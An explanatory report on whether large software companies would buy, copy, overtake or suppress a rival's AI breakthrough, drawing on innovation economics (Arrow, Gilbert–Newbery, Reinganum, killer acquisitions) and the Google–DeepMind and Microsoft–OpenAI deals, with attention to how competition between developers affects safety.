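# Whether a large software company would buy, copy or suppress a rival's AI breakthrough, and how competition between developers affects safety

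## The question and its background

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system that could do most of the intellectual work people do, unlike a program for a single job such as translation or chess. Large software companies and small research firms both want to build it, and if a small firm gets well ahead, a large one must decide how to respond. In *Is Google Secretly Creating an AGI?* (June 2007), Ben Goertzel said he thought Google was not, and predicted that if the company ever had an AGI, it would "buy it rather than build it".

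Goertzel had a stake in the answer because he ran Novamente. Conscious Robots' *Ben Goertzel* (2008) described it as a software company of just over twenty people whose past and current clients included the defence contractor Northrop Grumman and two American health agencies. He admitted that Google's lack of interest suited him.

As evidence, Goertzel described a talk he had given to Google's researchers. Peter Norvig, then the director of research, introduced him with a joke, which Goertzel retold from memory. Larry Page, Google's co-founder, had asked whether they shouldn't be doing something about "Strong AI", so Norvig had put human-level intelligence into the planning spreadsheet for 2030, and within the hour a colleague had added a Macintosh version for 90 days later. A friend of Goertzel's had interviewed at Google and found the company more interested in his programming than his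 research. Goertzel argued from this that Google's culture was poorly suited to developing AGI. Google hired great coders and thought in terms of data, whereas he saw AGI as a conceptual problem about how cognition works. He reasoned that companies grow large by shipping things that make money quickly, so the habits that had made Google rich were wrong for developing AGI. He did concede that Google could start an AGI project whenever it liked, at a cost it would hardly notice.

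Others saw Google differently. A few months earlier, Mahoney had written in *Google Founder* (2007) that Google had the money, brains, computing power and motive to solve AI itself. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, expected little from big companies and said he would look to neuroscientists and AGI start-ups, in a 2011 telephone conversation later published in edited form (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011). He made an exception for Google, "which actually is working on AGI". Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, was on the same call and raised the possibility that Google or Facebook would develop something that changed everyone's idea of intelligent systems.

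The evidence partly supports both camps. Google did buy AI companies, most famously London's DeepMind in 2014. But Google's own researchers developed the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and the most general systems of 2026 owe a great deal to the code-and-data mentality that Goertzel thought would never suffice.

### What an AGI project was, and who paid for it

In 2007 an AGI project was usually a small team with a theory of the mind and a program that implemented part of it. Most AI researchers worked on narrow problems, and some of them believed that enough narrow solutions would eventually add up to a general one. Goertzel disagreed, and in Nason's interview *Ben Goertzel* he called narrow and general AI "qualitatively very different problems".

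Money was scarce. In 2010 Goertzel estimated that the smallest team that could move reasonably fast would need 33 people at about $130,000 a year each. With hardware and an office, that came to about $5 million a year, or $25 million over five years, for a system with roughly the abilities of a toddler. Plenty of rich people could have paid that, and he had spoken to several. But a cautious donor would ask the AI expert at the local university, who would probably answer that human-level AI was centuries off.

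In 2009 Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, proposed a different way to fund AGI development. As he understood it, the Singularity Institute, a non-profit worried about the dangers of AGI, favoured a single coordinated effort towards a provably correct design. Legg thought that relying on one effort would almost certainly fail. He suggested a parent organisation, something like a venture capital company, that would back several promising teams, drop those that made no progress and take on new ones. General work on safety would continue in the background. Once a team began to make serious progress, the effort would shift to making that team's design as safe as possible.

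In August 2012, The Next Web's *AI-focused Vicarious lands $15m from Dustin Moskovitz, others* reported that Vicarious, a start-up trying to replicate the brain's powers of recognition, had raised $15 million in venture capital from investors including the firm of Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder. On a discussion forum about AI risk, one contributor considered what would happen if the deal led to $450 million of similar projects over ten years, with a third spent on basic research. The contributor estimated that this would buy about 1,500 person-years of work on AGI, by people with strong incentives to make it run but no strong incentive to make it safe. Another contributor thought 1,500 person-years over a decade would add little, because perhaps 10,000 researchers were already working in AI and related fields.

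Vicarious ended up with Google's parent company, Alphabet, as Goertzel would have guessed. Alphabet's robotics company Intrinsic announced in 2022 that it had agreed to buy Vicarious, and that a smaller group, including Vicarious's chief technology officer, would join DeepMind. Intrinsic became part of Google itself in 2026, The American Bazaar reported.

### The incumbent, the challenger and four responses

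An incumbent is a large company that already earns most of the profit in a market the new technology could disrupt. Google in web search is the clearest example. A challenger is the smaller developer that has made the advance. People inside incumbents know about the danger. Willison (2024) reproduced an internal message in which Eric Lehman, then at Google, warned that another company, "or even a startup", could build the machine-learning system that mattered. He pointed to translation, where the new methods had mostly eliminated past advantages. Google had invested heavily and done well, but a small startup still beat its translator on benchmarks.

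The incumbent can respond in four ways. It can buy, which covers taking over the challenger, acquiring a stake in it, licensing its technology or hiring its staff. It can copy the challenger's advance. It can overtake the challenger, using more money, people and machines to reach the same ability or a better one by its own route. Or it can suppress the advance, which means taking any step that keeps it off the market or holds it back.

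A company can combine these responses. It may buy a rival to suppress its project by closing it, which economists call a killer acquisition. It may also hire away the team behind an advance and have them build it again, which is part purchase and part copy. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI when Fortune still described it as a San Francisco start-up, and has since also developed its own models.

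All four responses require the incumbent to recognise the advance, which it might not do. In 2010 Goertzel was sure he had a workable design but could not convince people with the money to fund it, and there is still no agreement that it would have worked. A large company assessing start-ups at the time faced dozens of equally confident claims.

### What a breakthrough consists of

In this report, a breakthrough is an advance that gives its holder AI capabilities rivals cannot yet match. It may lie in a published idea, an unpublished method, a model's weights (the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves), data, staff knowledge, or the computing power needed to make any of these work. The large company's options depend a good deal on where the breakthrough lies.

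| Component | Buying it | Copying it | Withholding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published idea | Unnecessary | Open to anyone with the skill and the machines | Too late, unless a patent covers it |
| Unpublished method | Comes with the company or its staff | Rivals must rediscover it or infer it from the product | Works while the staff stay and keep quiet |
| Trained weights | A licence or takeover can transfer them whole | Theft gives an exact copy; training another model on the outputs (distillation) gives a partial one | The owner can sell access and keep the file |
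| Data | Often available under licence | Easy for public text, hard for private records | Works for private records |
| Staff know-how | Available by hiring | Slow, and partly a matter of practice | Contracts delay departures |
| Computing power | For sale, within the limits of supply | Rivals must build or rent their own | A supplier can refuse or ration it |

The transformer belongs in the first row because the whole field adopted it, including Google's rivals. Know-how is harder for a company to keep than a file, because employees take it with them when they leave. Windows Central relayed a report that Google used aggressive non-compete clauses at DeepMind, and even a year's paid leave, to stop researchers from taking their know-how to a competitor.

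Lehman also had doubts about how well data protects an incumbent. In the message that Willison reproduced, he concluded from BERT, an early Google language model, that learning from raw text could largely replace huge amounts of user feedback. If so, a search company's record of its users' clicks protects it less than one might expect, because a start-up can get raw text too.

Computing power is the component a challenger is most likely to lack, and needing it can be a reason to sell. In mid-2008, *blog bit*, a message on the mailing list of Goertzel's open-source project OpenCog, passed on a report that Microsoft might pay about $100 million for Powerset, a start-up with a new kind of search engine. The message suggested that a deal could solve Powerset's main problem, the huge amount of computing its method required.

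How much each ingredient counts is partly measurable. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, took 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. For each they had the score *y* on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and the amount of computation *c* that went into training. They then fitted the equation

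ln(*y* / (1 − *y*)) = β₀ + β log *c* + δ + ν + ε

in which δ depends on when the model came out and so captures what the whole field had learned by then, ν depends on the developer and captures what it does better than others, and ε is whatever is peculiar to the one model. Ten times the training compute adds 0.79 to the left-hand side, enough to lift a model from a score of 50 per cent to about 69. And because the terms simply add up, any advantage in know-how translates into a multiple of computing power. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, gets 2.3 times as much out of its compute as a typical small developer does. For Microsoft the estimate is 60.5, although Mertens and colleagues count good data and the use of "teacher" models under this heading, so part of such an edge may descend from some larger model.

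These advantages matter less at the frontier. Computing power accounts for 80 to 90 per cent of the performance of the best models. Training compute grew almost 5,000-fold between the top model of the first period and the top model of the last, while knowledge shared across the field contributed a factor of 7.5. On these figures, an incumbent no more efficient than a small developer could cancel DeepSeek's edge with 2.3 times the computing power, an ordinary purchase for a company of Google's size.

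I would be a mistake, though, to read this as proof that money always beats ideas.

The developer term ν is a fixed average for each company over the whole period. A sudden advance at one company would mostly appear in the leftover term, ε, which Mertens and colleagues say may include company innovations that vary over time. This term explains between 32 and 47 per cent of the variation in scores, depending on the sample, and among the major developers a model at the 90th percentile uses its compute 41 times more efficiently than one at the 10th. The study is good evidence that a company's standing advantages in method are modest at the frontier, but much weaker evidence about a breakthrough, and its data stop in March 2025.

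### Who is who in late 2026

Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta are the obvious incumbents, with profits from search, office software, cloud computing, retail and advertising. OpenAI and Anthropic began as challengers, and Google still has reason to see them that way in search, but to a research company with forty employees they are now incumbents too. Kiplinger's *AI Start-Ups Keep Soaring Higher* puts Anthropic's valuation at $1.2 trillion and OpenAI's at $852 billion.

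Several of the new challengers come from people who worked at the older companies. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence, which Kiplinger values at $32 billion. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines Lab, which Kiplinger values at $45 billion. Jeff Dean, until recently Google's chief scientist, has raised $1.2 billion for a company called Discovery Loop, according to a Financial Times report relayed by AIAIAI.FYI's *Startups*. Other challengers, among them Reflection AI in the United States and Mistral in France, compete by releasing open models. Newcomer's *Competing ARR Estimates & Fuzzy Valuation Math in the Spotlight* describes their latest releases as a bid to win customers from Chinese developers such as DeepSeek.

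Citing The Economist, Singh, in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, counts 29 new research companies that raised a total of $23 billion in two years. That is about fifty times what the worried forum contributor imagined in 2012 for ten companies. Fewer than 35 per cent of the 29 had released a commercial product. An incumbent assessing a company without a product has no sales to go by and must judge its people and research.

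### Why the response matters for safety

Suppose two incumbents and one challenger are developing AI, and the challenger is a year ahead. If an incumbent buys the challenger, two developers remain, and one of them has the year's lead and far more computing power than the challenger had. If the incumbents copy the advance, three developers remain and the lead is gone. If an incumbent overtakes the challenger, three developers remain and the incumbent leads. If an incumbent suppresses the breakthrough, two developers remain, and neither has it until somebody finds it again.

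The number of developers and how close they are to each other in progress matter because a company that fears losing may cut its precautions to save time. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a formal model of this possibility. Singh reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, argued that competition between developers could make safety harder to prioritise.

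Who controls an AI breakthrough matters separately from how fast it is developed. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* describes a poll in which experts separately estimated the chance of a harmful outcome if the first AGI came from an open-source project, the United States military or a for-profit company. Legg's 2009 plan also depended on control, since a parent organisation that funds the leading team can redirect it towards safety. An incumbent that buys a challenger gains the same power, but its shareholders may want the product shipped. If it copies the challenger instead, both companies have the technology, and neither can make the other wait.

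## What the incumbent stands to gain or lose

An incumbent has to work out what a breakthrough is worth to it before deciding whether to buy, copy, overtake or suppress it. Economists have studied this problem since the early 1960s, mostly for patents and factories. One of their best-known results is that a monopolist has less reason than a newcomer to want an innovation. Another, which seems to contradict the first, is that a monopolist will outbid a newcomer for it. Each result holds under its own assumptions, and an invented example helps to show why.

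Suppose an incumbent earns 100 from a product such as a search engine. A challenger has made an advance, but someone must still spend *K* to turn it into a product. The unit could be a million or a billion dollars, and all figures cover the same period.

| What happens | Incumbent earns | Challenger earns |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody launches the new product | 100 | 0 |
| The challenger launches it | 30 | 50 − *K* |
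| The incumbent owns the advance and uses it | 130 − *K* | 0, plus whatever it sold for |
| The incumbent owns the advance and shelves it | 100 | 0, plus whatever it sold for |

### The replacement effect

Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, considered a new process that cuts the cost of making one unit of a product from *c* to *c*′. He compared two industries. In one, a monopolist makes the product and only the monopolist can invent. In the other, many competing firms make the product, and an inventor can charge them a royalty to use the new process.

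A monopolist whose profit rises from *P* to *P*′ because of the invention gains only *P*′ − *P*. In the competitive industry, the inventor's gain depends on the size of the saving. If the saving is very large, the most profitable price for the product is below *c*, and no firm using the old process can match it. The inventor sets the royalty to produce that price and collects all of *P*′, which is *P* more than the monopolist gains. Economists call such an innovation drastic, meaning that its owner can ignore competition from the old product.

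If the saving is smaller, the inventor can charge a royalty of at most *c* − *c*′, because firms would go back to the old process if it charged more. It earns this royalty on everything the competitive industry sells. A monopolist sells less, because it holds output down to keep the price up, and Arrow proved that it gains less than *c* − *c*′ on each unit it sells. The monopolist therefore has the weaker incentive here too.

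This is called the replacement effect, a name that *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* (Gilbert, 2006) credits to the economist Jean Tirole. Much of what the monopolist earns from the innovation only replaces profit it already had. In the example, an incumbent facing no threat of entry would gain 30 from the advance before paying *K*, and the challenger would gain 50. *Killer Acquisitions* (Cunningham, Ederer and Ma) cites some evidence of this effect from studies of hard disk drives and chip-making equipment, where the threat to existing sales made established firms reluctant to innovate.

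Arrow's result depends on the monopolist being secure. He wrote that a temporary monopoly, open to newcomers with their own innovations, should count as closer to competition. Google hardly fits his definition of a monopoly, because one of its employees was warning colleagues about start-ups. The result would apply better to an advance that an incumbent believes nobody else is close to making. If Google's managers in 2007 thought that AGI was decades away for everyone, they had little to lose by not pursuing it.

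Arrow also dealt only with cheaper ways to make the same product, whereas an AI breakthrough usually leads to a new one. *Product Innovation Incentives* finds that his ranking can reverse for new products. In one of its models, the monopolist has the stronger incentive whenever the new product is better than the old one, because a company with both products can sell them side by side. Gilbert describes a similar 1998 model by Greenstein and Ramey, in which a monopolist uses the two products to separate customers who will pay a lot from customers who won't. A search company could do this by keeping its free search page and selling a paid assistant next to it, while the challenger would have only the assistant. According to Gilbert, the newcomer again has the stronger incentive if the new product makes the old one obsolete, since the monopolist then has only one product worth selling.

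### The efficiency effect

In 1982 Richard Gilbert and David Newbery removed Arrow's assumption that nobody else could enter. In their model a monopolist and a newcomer compete for a patent, and whoever spends more on research is certain to get it. The newcomer will spend up to the profit it could make competing with the monopolist. The monopolist will spend up to the profit it would lose by becoming one of two competitors. Two competitors usually earn less between them than one monopolist does, because they undercut each other, so the monopolist is willing to spend more. Economists call this the efficiency effect.

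If *K* = 20 in the example, an incumbent that owns the advance earns 110, and one that lets the challenger launch earns 30, so the incumbent will pay up to 80 for the advance. The challenger would make 30 on its own, so any price between 30 and 80 leaves both better off. The gap of 50 between those prices is the difference between the 130 that a single owner takes in and the 80 (30 + 50) that two rivals take in together.

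The replacement effect and the efficiency effect seem to conflict because they make different assumptions about what the monopolist earns without the innovation. Arrow's monopolist compares 130 with the 100 it will keep in any case, while Gilbert and Newbery's compares 130 with the 30 it would otherwise be left with. Shapiro (2012), in *Competition and Innovation*, covers both situations with one principle, that companies innovate for the prospect of "gaining or protecting profitable sales". A secure monopolist has little reason to innovate because it has few sales to gain and doesn't need to protect the ones it has.

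Most incumbents are somewhere between Arrow's case and Gilbert and Newbery's. Suppose neither firm has the advance yet, and let *q* be the chance that the challenger will get it if the incumbent doesn't. An incumbent without the advance can then expect 100 − 70*q*. As long as *K* is below 30, getting the advance is worth 30 + 70*q* − *K* to the incumbent and 50 − *K* to the challenger. The challenger gains more when *q* is 0, as in Arrow's case, and the incumbent gains more when *q* is 1, as in Gilbert and Newbery's. The two gains are equal when *q* is two-sevenths, or about 29 per cent. So the efficiency effect can dominate even when the incumbent thinks the challenger is unlikely to succeed.

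The bidding model implicitly assumes that nobody can sell the patent afterwards, which matters a great deal when the incumbent can buy the challenger. Salant (1982) pointed this out in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, and argued that if the winner can sell the patent, newcomers who are better at research will always win the race. Instead of outspending them, the monopolist can wait for the challenger to succeed and then make an offer, because the advance is still worth 80 to the incumbent and 30 to the challenger. Goertzel predicted roughly this behaviour for Google, though his reasons had to do with the company's culture.

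### When it pays to buy and shelve

An incumbent that has bought the advance still has to decide whether to use it. Using it brings in 130 − *K* and shelving it brings in 100, so the incumbent develops the product only if *K* is below 30. The challenger would have launched at any *K* below 50, so if *K* is between 30 and 50, the incumbent shelves a product that the challenger would have launched.

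At *K* = 40, for instance, the incumbent would have 90 if it developed the product, 100 if it shelved it, and only 30 if the challenger launched. It would therefore pay up to 70 for an advance it doesn't intend to use. The challenger could make only 10 by launching, so the two should easily agree on a price. If *K* is above 50, the challenger wouldn't launch, so the incumbent has no reason to pay.

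Cunningham, Ederer and Ma explain killer acquisitions by combining the two effects. The efficiency effect leads the incumbent to buy the project, and the replacement effect leads it to stop work on it. In their model, an incumbent first decides whether to buy out an entrepreneur with an unfinished project. Whoever owns the project then decides whether to pay to continue it, without being sure it will succeed, and finally the firms compete. In the drug industry, they found this pattern of buying a project and stopping it in a small share of purchases.

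In the model, a company has a motive for such a purchase only if it already has a product that the project would compete with. A company with no search business, for example, would gain nothing by shelving the advance, because it would have no search profits to protect. Cunningham and colleagues also show that competition, whether current or expected soon, weakens the motive because it leaves the incumbent less profit to protect. In the example, the range runs from 30 to 50 because the new product would add only 30 to the incumbent's profit but would bring the challenger 50, so anything that brings those two figures closer together narrows the range.

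### What copying does to the price

So far the incumbent has had no way to respond to a launch. Suppose instead that *K* is 20 and the incumbent can copy the advance once the challenger's product is out. Copying costs 5 and raises the incumbent's earnings from 30 to 45, which leaves it with 40 after the cost. Buying the challenger would still bring it 110, so the most it will pay falls from 80 to 70.

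The challenger may lose more from copying than the incumbent gains. The challenger expected to earn 50 as the only seller of the new product, but it will earn less if the incumbent sells a copy. If it expects to earn less than 20, it won't launch, because it doesn't expect to recover *K*. The incumbent then keeps its 100 without buying anyone. It might still want the advance for itself, but it would pay at most 10, the difference between 110 and 100. An incumbent that is good enough at copying is therefore in the same position as Arrow's secure monopolist, with only a weak reason to innovate.

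Shapiro argues that rapid imitation discourages innovation because it leaves even a successful innovator with low profits. How much this matters for a particular breakthrough depends on how long it takes to copy. A challenger that has the market to itself for two years may recover its costs before the copy arrives, and can then hold out for a better price.

### Drastic innovations and uncertain research

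If the innovation in this example is drastic instead, whoever owns it earns 130 before *K*, and the other firm earns nothing. At *K* = 20, the advance is worth 110 to the challenger. It is also worth 110 to the incumbent, which would otherwise earn nothing. The incumbent no longer has a bidding advantage, because the market is worth 130 whichever firm owns the advance.

The tie holds only if the incumbent would use what it bought. At *K* = 60, the challenger could make 70 by launching, but the incumbent would pay up to 100 to shelve the advance and keep selling its old product. So a drastic innovation that is expensive to finish can still lead to a killer acquisition.

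Research is also uncertain, and this favours the challenger. Jennifer Reinganum replaced Gilbert and Newbery's auction with a model in which spending more makes a discovery more likely but never certain. If a firm's spending gives it a success rate *h*, its chance of making the discovery by date *t* is 1 − *e*^(−*ht*). Neither firm can be sure of beating the other, so the incumbent always has some chance of keeping its old profit even if it does nothing, which makes success less valuable to it.

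If the incumbent doesn't get the advance, the challenger will get it with probability *q*. With a drastic innovation, success is worth 30 + 100*q* − *K* to the incumbent and 130 − *K* to the challenger. At even odds, that is 80 for the incumbent and 130 for the challenger, before subtracting *K*. The two values are equal only if *q* is 1. Reinganum (1984), in *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly*, concluded that the incumbent will invest less than the challenger and will more often than not fail to get the patent. She therefore thought lasting monopolies were much less of a worry than Gilbert and Newbery had suggested.

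Her conclusion has limits too. Gilbert notes that the incumbent may again have the stronger incentive when the innovation isn't drastic and the old technology is a close substitute for the new one. He found it easy to construct cases in which the incumbent invests at more than twice the newcomer's rate, even though discovery is uncertain.

Reinganum's model also assumes that a firm's chance of success depends only on what it spends now, so years of earlier research don't improve it. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* objects that such a contest isn't a race, because nobody can pull ahead. Models without uncertainty are at the other extreme, since a tiny lead is enough to make everyone else give up. Gilbert also describes simulations by Ulrich Doraszelski in which success depends on both experience and luck. In some of them, the leader reduces its research effort and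 relies on what it already knows, while the firm behind spends more to catch up.

Much of what a company uses to develop AI carries over from one project to the next, including data centres, trained models and experienced staff. Mertens and colleagues found that computing power explained most of the performance of the best models. I would therefore be wary of applying Reinganum's result to the steady improvement of existing systems. It fits better where a small team might find a method that large companies' accumulated resources don't help them find.

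### Whether general AI would be drastic

Whether general AI would be a drastic innovation, one that leaves customers little reason to keep paying for the old products, depends on its price as well as its ability. It seems likely to be capable enough, but it may cost much more per answer than a search engine, and people looking up a train time might stay with the search engine. Google still makes large profits from search almost four years after OpenAI released ChatGPT, so language models have not been drastic for search so far.

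The owner must also be the only developer with the breakthrough. A general AI could make search engines worthless and still earn its owner only modest profits if three other developers had something similar. It would be drastic compared with the old product but not compared with the other developers' systems. The example, in which the owner gets 130 and everyone else gets nothing, assumes that the owner keeps its lead.

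General AI also differs from most innovations in that much of its profit might come from markets where the incumbent currently sells nothing. Suppose the advance would earn its owner 1,000 in total, while wiping out the old product and its profit of 100. A secure monopolist would gain 900 and a newcomer 1,000, so their incentives are almost the same. With the earlier figure of 130, the newcomer's incentive was more than four times as large. Arrow proved the general result that, as an invention gets better, the gap between the two incentives never exceeds the old monopoly profit and their ratio keeps falling towards one.

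Shelving also becomes much less attractive. The incumbent would now shelve the advance only if *K* were above 900. A company's response therefore depends on what it thinks the advance is. If its managers see a somewhat better search engine, they may want to protect the old one, but if they see general AI, then on grounds of profit alone they should want to own and use it.

### Where the bidding argument could fail

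The argument that an incumbent will outbid a challenger depends on there being only one buyer, and in 2026 several companies could afford a promising start-up. A second buyer with no existing profit to protect would value the advance about as much as the challenger does, or somewhat more if it has cheaper computing power. If it could finish the product for 10 rather than 20, it would pay up to 40, and the incumbent would have to bid more than 40 instead of 30.

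When several incumbents share a market, each would prefer that another buy the challenger and shelve the advance, because all of them would benefit but only the buyer would pay. Gilbert reports a related 1985 result by John Vickers. If several incumbents compete and the innovation is only a small improvement, a newcomer will bid more for it than any of them, because an incumbent that wins still faces all its old competitors.

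Ownership has to be enforceable as well. Gilbert and Newbery assumed that the patent was the only way into the market and that it gave perfect protection. Gilbert himself cites studies showing that patents give little protection in many industries. Buying a challenger doesn't stop another team from finding the same method, which matters most if the incumbent wants to shelve the method. At *K* = 40 the incumbent would pay up to 70 to avoid competition, and each challenger would want at least 10. If seven challengers appeared in succession, buying them all would use up the entire benefit. The purchases might also attract more challengers hoping to be bought.

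The challenger must also be willing to sell. In the models it accepts any offer that beats its expected profit, but the founders of an AI company may care more about building the system themselves, or about who controls it. If the innovation is drastic, both firms also value the advance equally, so no price would make both better off. Such a price can exist if the incumbent has lower development costs. For example, if the finished product is worth 130 to either firm, and the challenger would spend 60 to finish it because it has to rent computing power, while the incumbent would spend only 20, then the advance is worth 70 to the challenger and 110 to the incumbent. Shapiro lists combining complementary assets in this way among the main reasons a merger can help innovation.

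The assumption I find hardest to accept for AI is that everyone knows what the advance is worth. Suppose *K* is 20 and the incumbent thinks the challenger's claims have only a one in ten chance of being true. If they are false, the incumbent keeps its 100 whether it buys or not, so it will pay at most a tenth of 80, or 8. The challenger, who is sure of the advance, won't take less than 30. They can agree only if the incumbent puts the chance at 37.5 per cent or more. Few of the people Goertzel asked for money gave his design anything like that chance.

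### The disclosure problem

The challenger could try to settle the matter by showing the incumbent how the advance works. But as Arrow pointed out, a buyer can't tell what information is worth until it has seen it, and by then it already has the information and doesn't need to pay. The seller could avoid this problem if it could enforce its rights over the use of the idea, but Arrow thought the law could never completely protect something so intangible.

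Arrow suggested that a buyer who can't inspect an idea may go by the average value of similar past ideas. For AGI designs, that average was very low for decades. The owner of a good design would then get the same poor offer as the owner of a bad one, and would have the most reason to refuse it. An incumbent that offers average prices should therefore expect to miss some of the best challengers.

AI companies have a partial way around this problem that was harder to find in 2007. A challenger with a trained model can let the incumbent test it without handing over the weights or explaining the method. The incumbent learns what the model can do, which is much of what it needs to know to set a price, but it can't be sure from the test that the method will keep working at a larger scale. The test also gives something away, because the incumbent could use the model's answers for distillation. This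 fits Arrow's remark that using information productively is "bound to reveal it, at least in part".

If the advance is an unpublished method and there is no model to test, the challenger can use a solution that Gilbert describes, which James Anton and Dennis Yao proposed in 1994 for inventors without a patent. The inventor reveals the know-how and threatens to license it to the buyer's competitors if the buyer doesn't pay. Paying is the buyer's better choice, because the idea is so valuable to it only if its competitors can't use it. The threat works only if a competitor is able to use the know-how, and a start-up dealing with Google in 2026 has several such competitors to choose from.

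## Buying the rival, a stake in it, or its staff

An incumbent that has decided to buy can take over the whole challenger or buy a minority stake that comes with rights to the challenger's technology. It can also make a licence-and-hire deal, in which it licenses the technology and hires the key staff without buying the company. The choice affects who can use the breakthrough and who can later decide that a system is too dangerous to release.

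| Form | What changes hands | Who controls the technology | Who employs the staff | Who makes later safety decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole company | All the shares | The incumbent | The incumbent, while they stay | The incumbent |
| Minority stake | Some shares and a licence | The challenger, though the incumbent can use whatever the licence covers | The challenger | The challenger for its own systems, the incumbent for products it builds under the licence |
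| Licence-and-hire deal | A licence and employment contracts | Both can use what existed at the time, and the incumbent owns what the team builds next | The incumbent, for those it hires | The incumbent for the team's new work, the remaining company for its old product |

These are only the defaults. A contract can change them, and DeepMind's founders tried to do so when they sold to Google.

### Google and DeepMind

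Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build AGI, a year after Legg had proposed a parent organisation to fund several competing teams. In 2013 they showed a program that had taught itself seven Atari video games and played three of them better than people could. *Inside big tech's quest for human-level A.I* (Kahn, 2020) describes the big technology companies as desperate to enter the field after that demonstration. Google already had an AI laboratory, Google Brain, but in January 2014 it also bought DeepMind, which had no product or revenue.

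Facebook also wanted to buy DeepMind. The Domains (2014) quotes a report that the two companies had been in serious talks late in 2013 and that it was unclear why the talks failed. USI's *Google acquires artificial intelligence start-up for 500 million dollars* (2014), a notice from a Swiss university, cites analysts who told the Financial Times that Google had offered better terms. At about the same time, Facebook set up its own laboratory under the leading researcher Yann LeCun.

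Nobody outside the deal knows exactly what Google paid for DeepMind. A spokeswoman confirmed the purchase to AFP (2014) but declined to say more. Reported prices include $400 million (Christian Science Monitor, *Google acquires artificial intelligence firm DeepMind*), more than $500 million (Efrati, 2014, *Google Beat Facebook for DeepMind, Creates Ethics Board*) and $650 million (Kahn). Even the highest is less than DeepMind's administrative expenses for 2018, which included staff and computing and came to $746 million. An independent DeepMind would have had to raise that money from investors every year without a product to show them.

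Google also had a defensive reason to buy DeepMind. According to The Christian Science Monitor, DeepMind had been hiring researchers away from Google and Facebook, so the purchase stopped it from competing for Google's staff.

In return, the founders asked for an ethics board to prevent abuse of the technology, and two people familiar with the deal told Efrati that Google had agreed to set one up. In 2019 Hal Hodson reported in The Economist's magazine 1843 that the two companies had also signed an agreement giving this board control of any AGI that DeepMind created. If so, buying DeepMind did not give Google full control of the AGI that DeepMind was founded to build. But Google never published the agreement or named the board's members, so outsiders could not tell whether the board had any real power.

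DeepMind's leaders evidently didn't think these arrangements were enough. Parmy Olson of The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that they had negotiated with Google for years over a separate legal structure, possibly like a non-profit's, because they thought no single company should control such powerful AI. Google ended the talks that year. Olson also reported that a board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review the ethics of DeepMind's work. In 2023 Google merged Google Brain into DeepMind and put Hassabis in charge of the combined lab, which develops Google's Gemini models.

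The founders had the most bargaining power before the sale, when Facebook was also bidding and Google could still lose them. Afterwards Google owned the shares and paid for the computers, and the founders could do little except threaten to leave. This doesn't prove that Google made worse safety decisions than an independent DeepMind would have. Hassabis may have more say over safety now that he runs all of Google's main AI research. But a founder who wants to keep control of a future AGI should be wary of relying on a private promise from the buyer.

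The purchase also helped create a new rival. Elon Musk had been an early investor in DeepMind, and Kahn reports that the sale alarmed him, partly because he didn't want one corporation to control the technology. In 2015 he helped found OpenAI as a non-profit, with $1 billion pledged by donors. Its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, came from Google Brain. OpenAI's founders started it because they didn't want a single corporation in control, whereas the newcomers in the previous section's bidding models hope to be bought.

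### Microsoft and OpenAI

OpenAI soon needed more money than its donors would give. In 2019 it created a for-profit arm, in which Microsoft invested $1 billion. Kahn saw the investment as a tacit admission that Microsoft's own research was falling behind. Microsoft became OpenAI's preferred partner for selling its technology, and OpenAI agreed to use only Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, so part of the money came back to Microsoft as computing fees. OpenAI's non-profit, not Microsoft, would own any AGI, and it also kept voting control of the for-profit arm.

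The licence therefore depended on what counted as AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces how the definition changed. In 2019 OpenAI agreed to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", and its charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". That definition is hard to apply in a contract. According to a report in The Information that Willison quotes, under a 2023 agreement OpenAI would instead have reached AGI once its systems could generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion in total.

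According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, and Microsoft reportedly feared that it would make the declaration early, on the strength of one very good model. Microsoft had paid for access to all of OpenAI's advances except AGI, the most important one, so OpenAI's decision would determine what Microsoft could use. Microsoft couldn't easily protect itself by building its own system either, because the earlier terms barred it from pursuing AGI without OpenAI, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*.

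Microsoft nevertheless had more power than its contract suggests. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Microsoft had no seat on the board and heard about the decision only shortly before the public did. It offered jobs to Altman and any staff who wanted to follow him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to accept. Microsoft already had a licence to OpenAI's models and ran the computers they needed, so it could plausibly have rebuilt the laboratory itself. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted against him left the board. People still disagree about how far the board acted out of concern for safety. But a board has little power to stop a dangerous project if the staff can quickly take it to an investor.

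The companies have since revised their agreement twice. OpenAI (2025) announced the first revision in October 2025, when its for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation, a company that must consider a stated public purpose as well as profit. Microsoft (2026) announced the second in April 2026.

| Subject | Terms of October 2025 | Terms of April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models and products | Licence to 2032, including models made after AGI | Licence to 2032, no longer exclusive |
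| Confidential research methods | Access until a panel verifies AGI, or to 2030 if that comes first | The announcement doesn't mention them |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft from its revenue | Continue until a panel verifies AGI | Continue to 2030, up to a cap, whatever progress OpenAI makes |
| Sale through other cloud companies | Restricted for some products | Allowed for all products |

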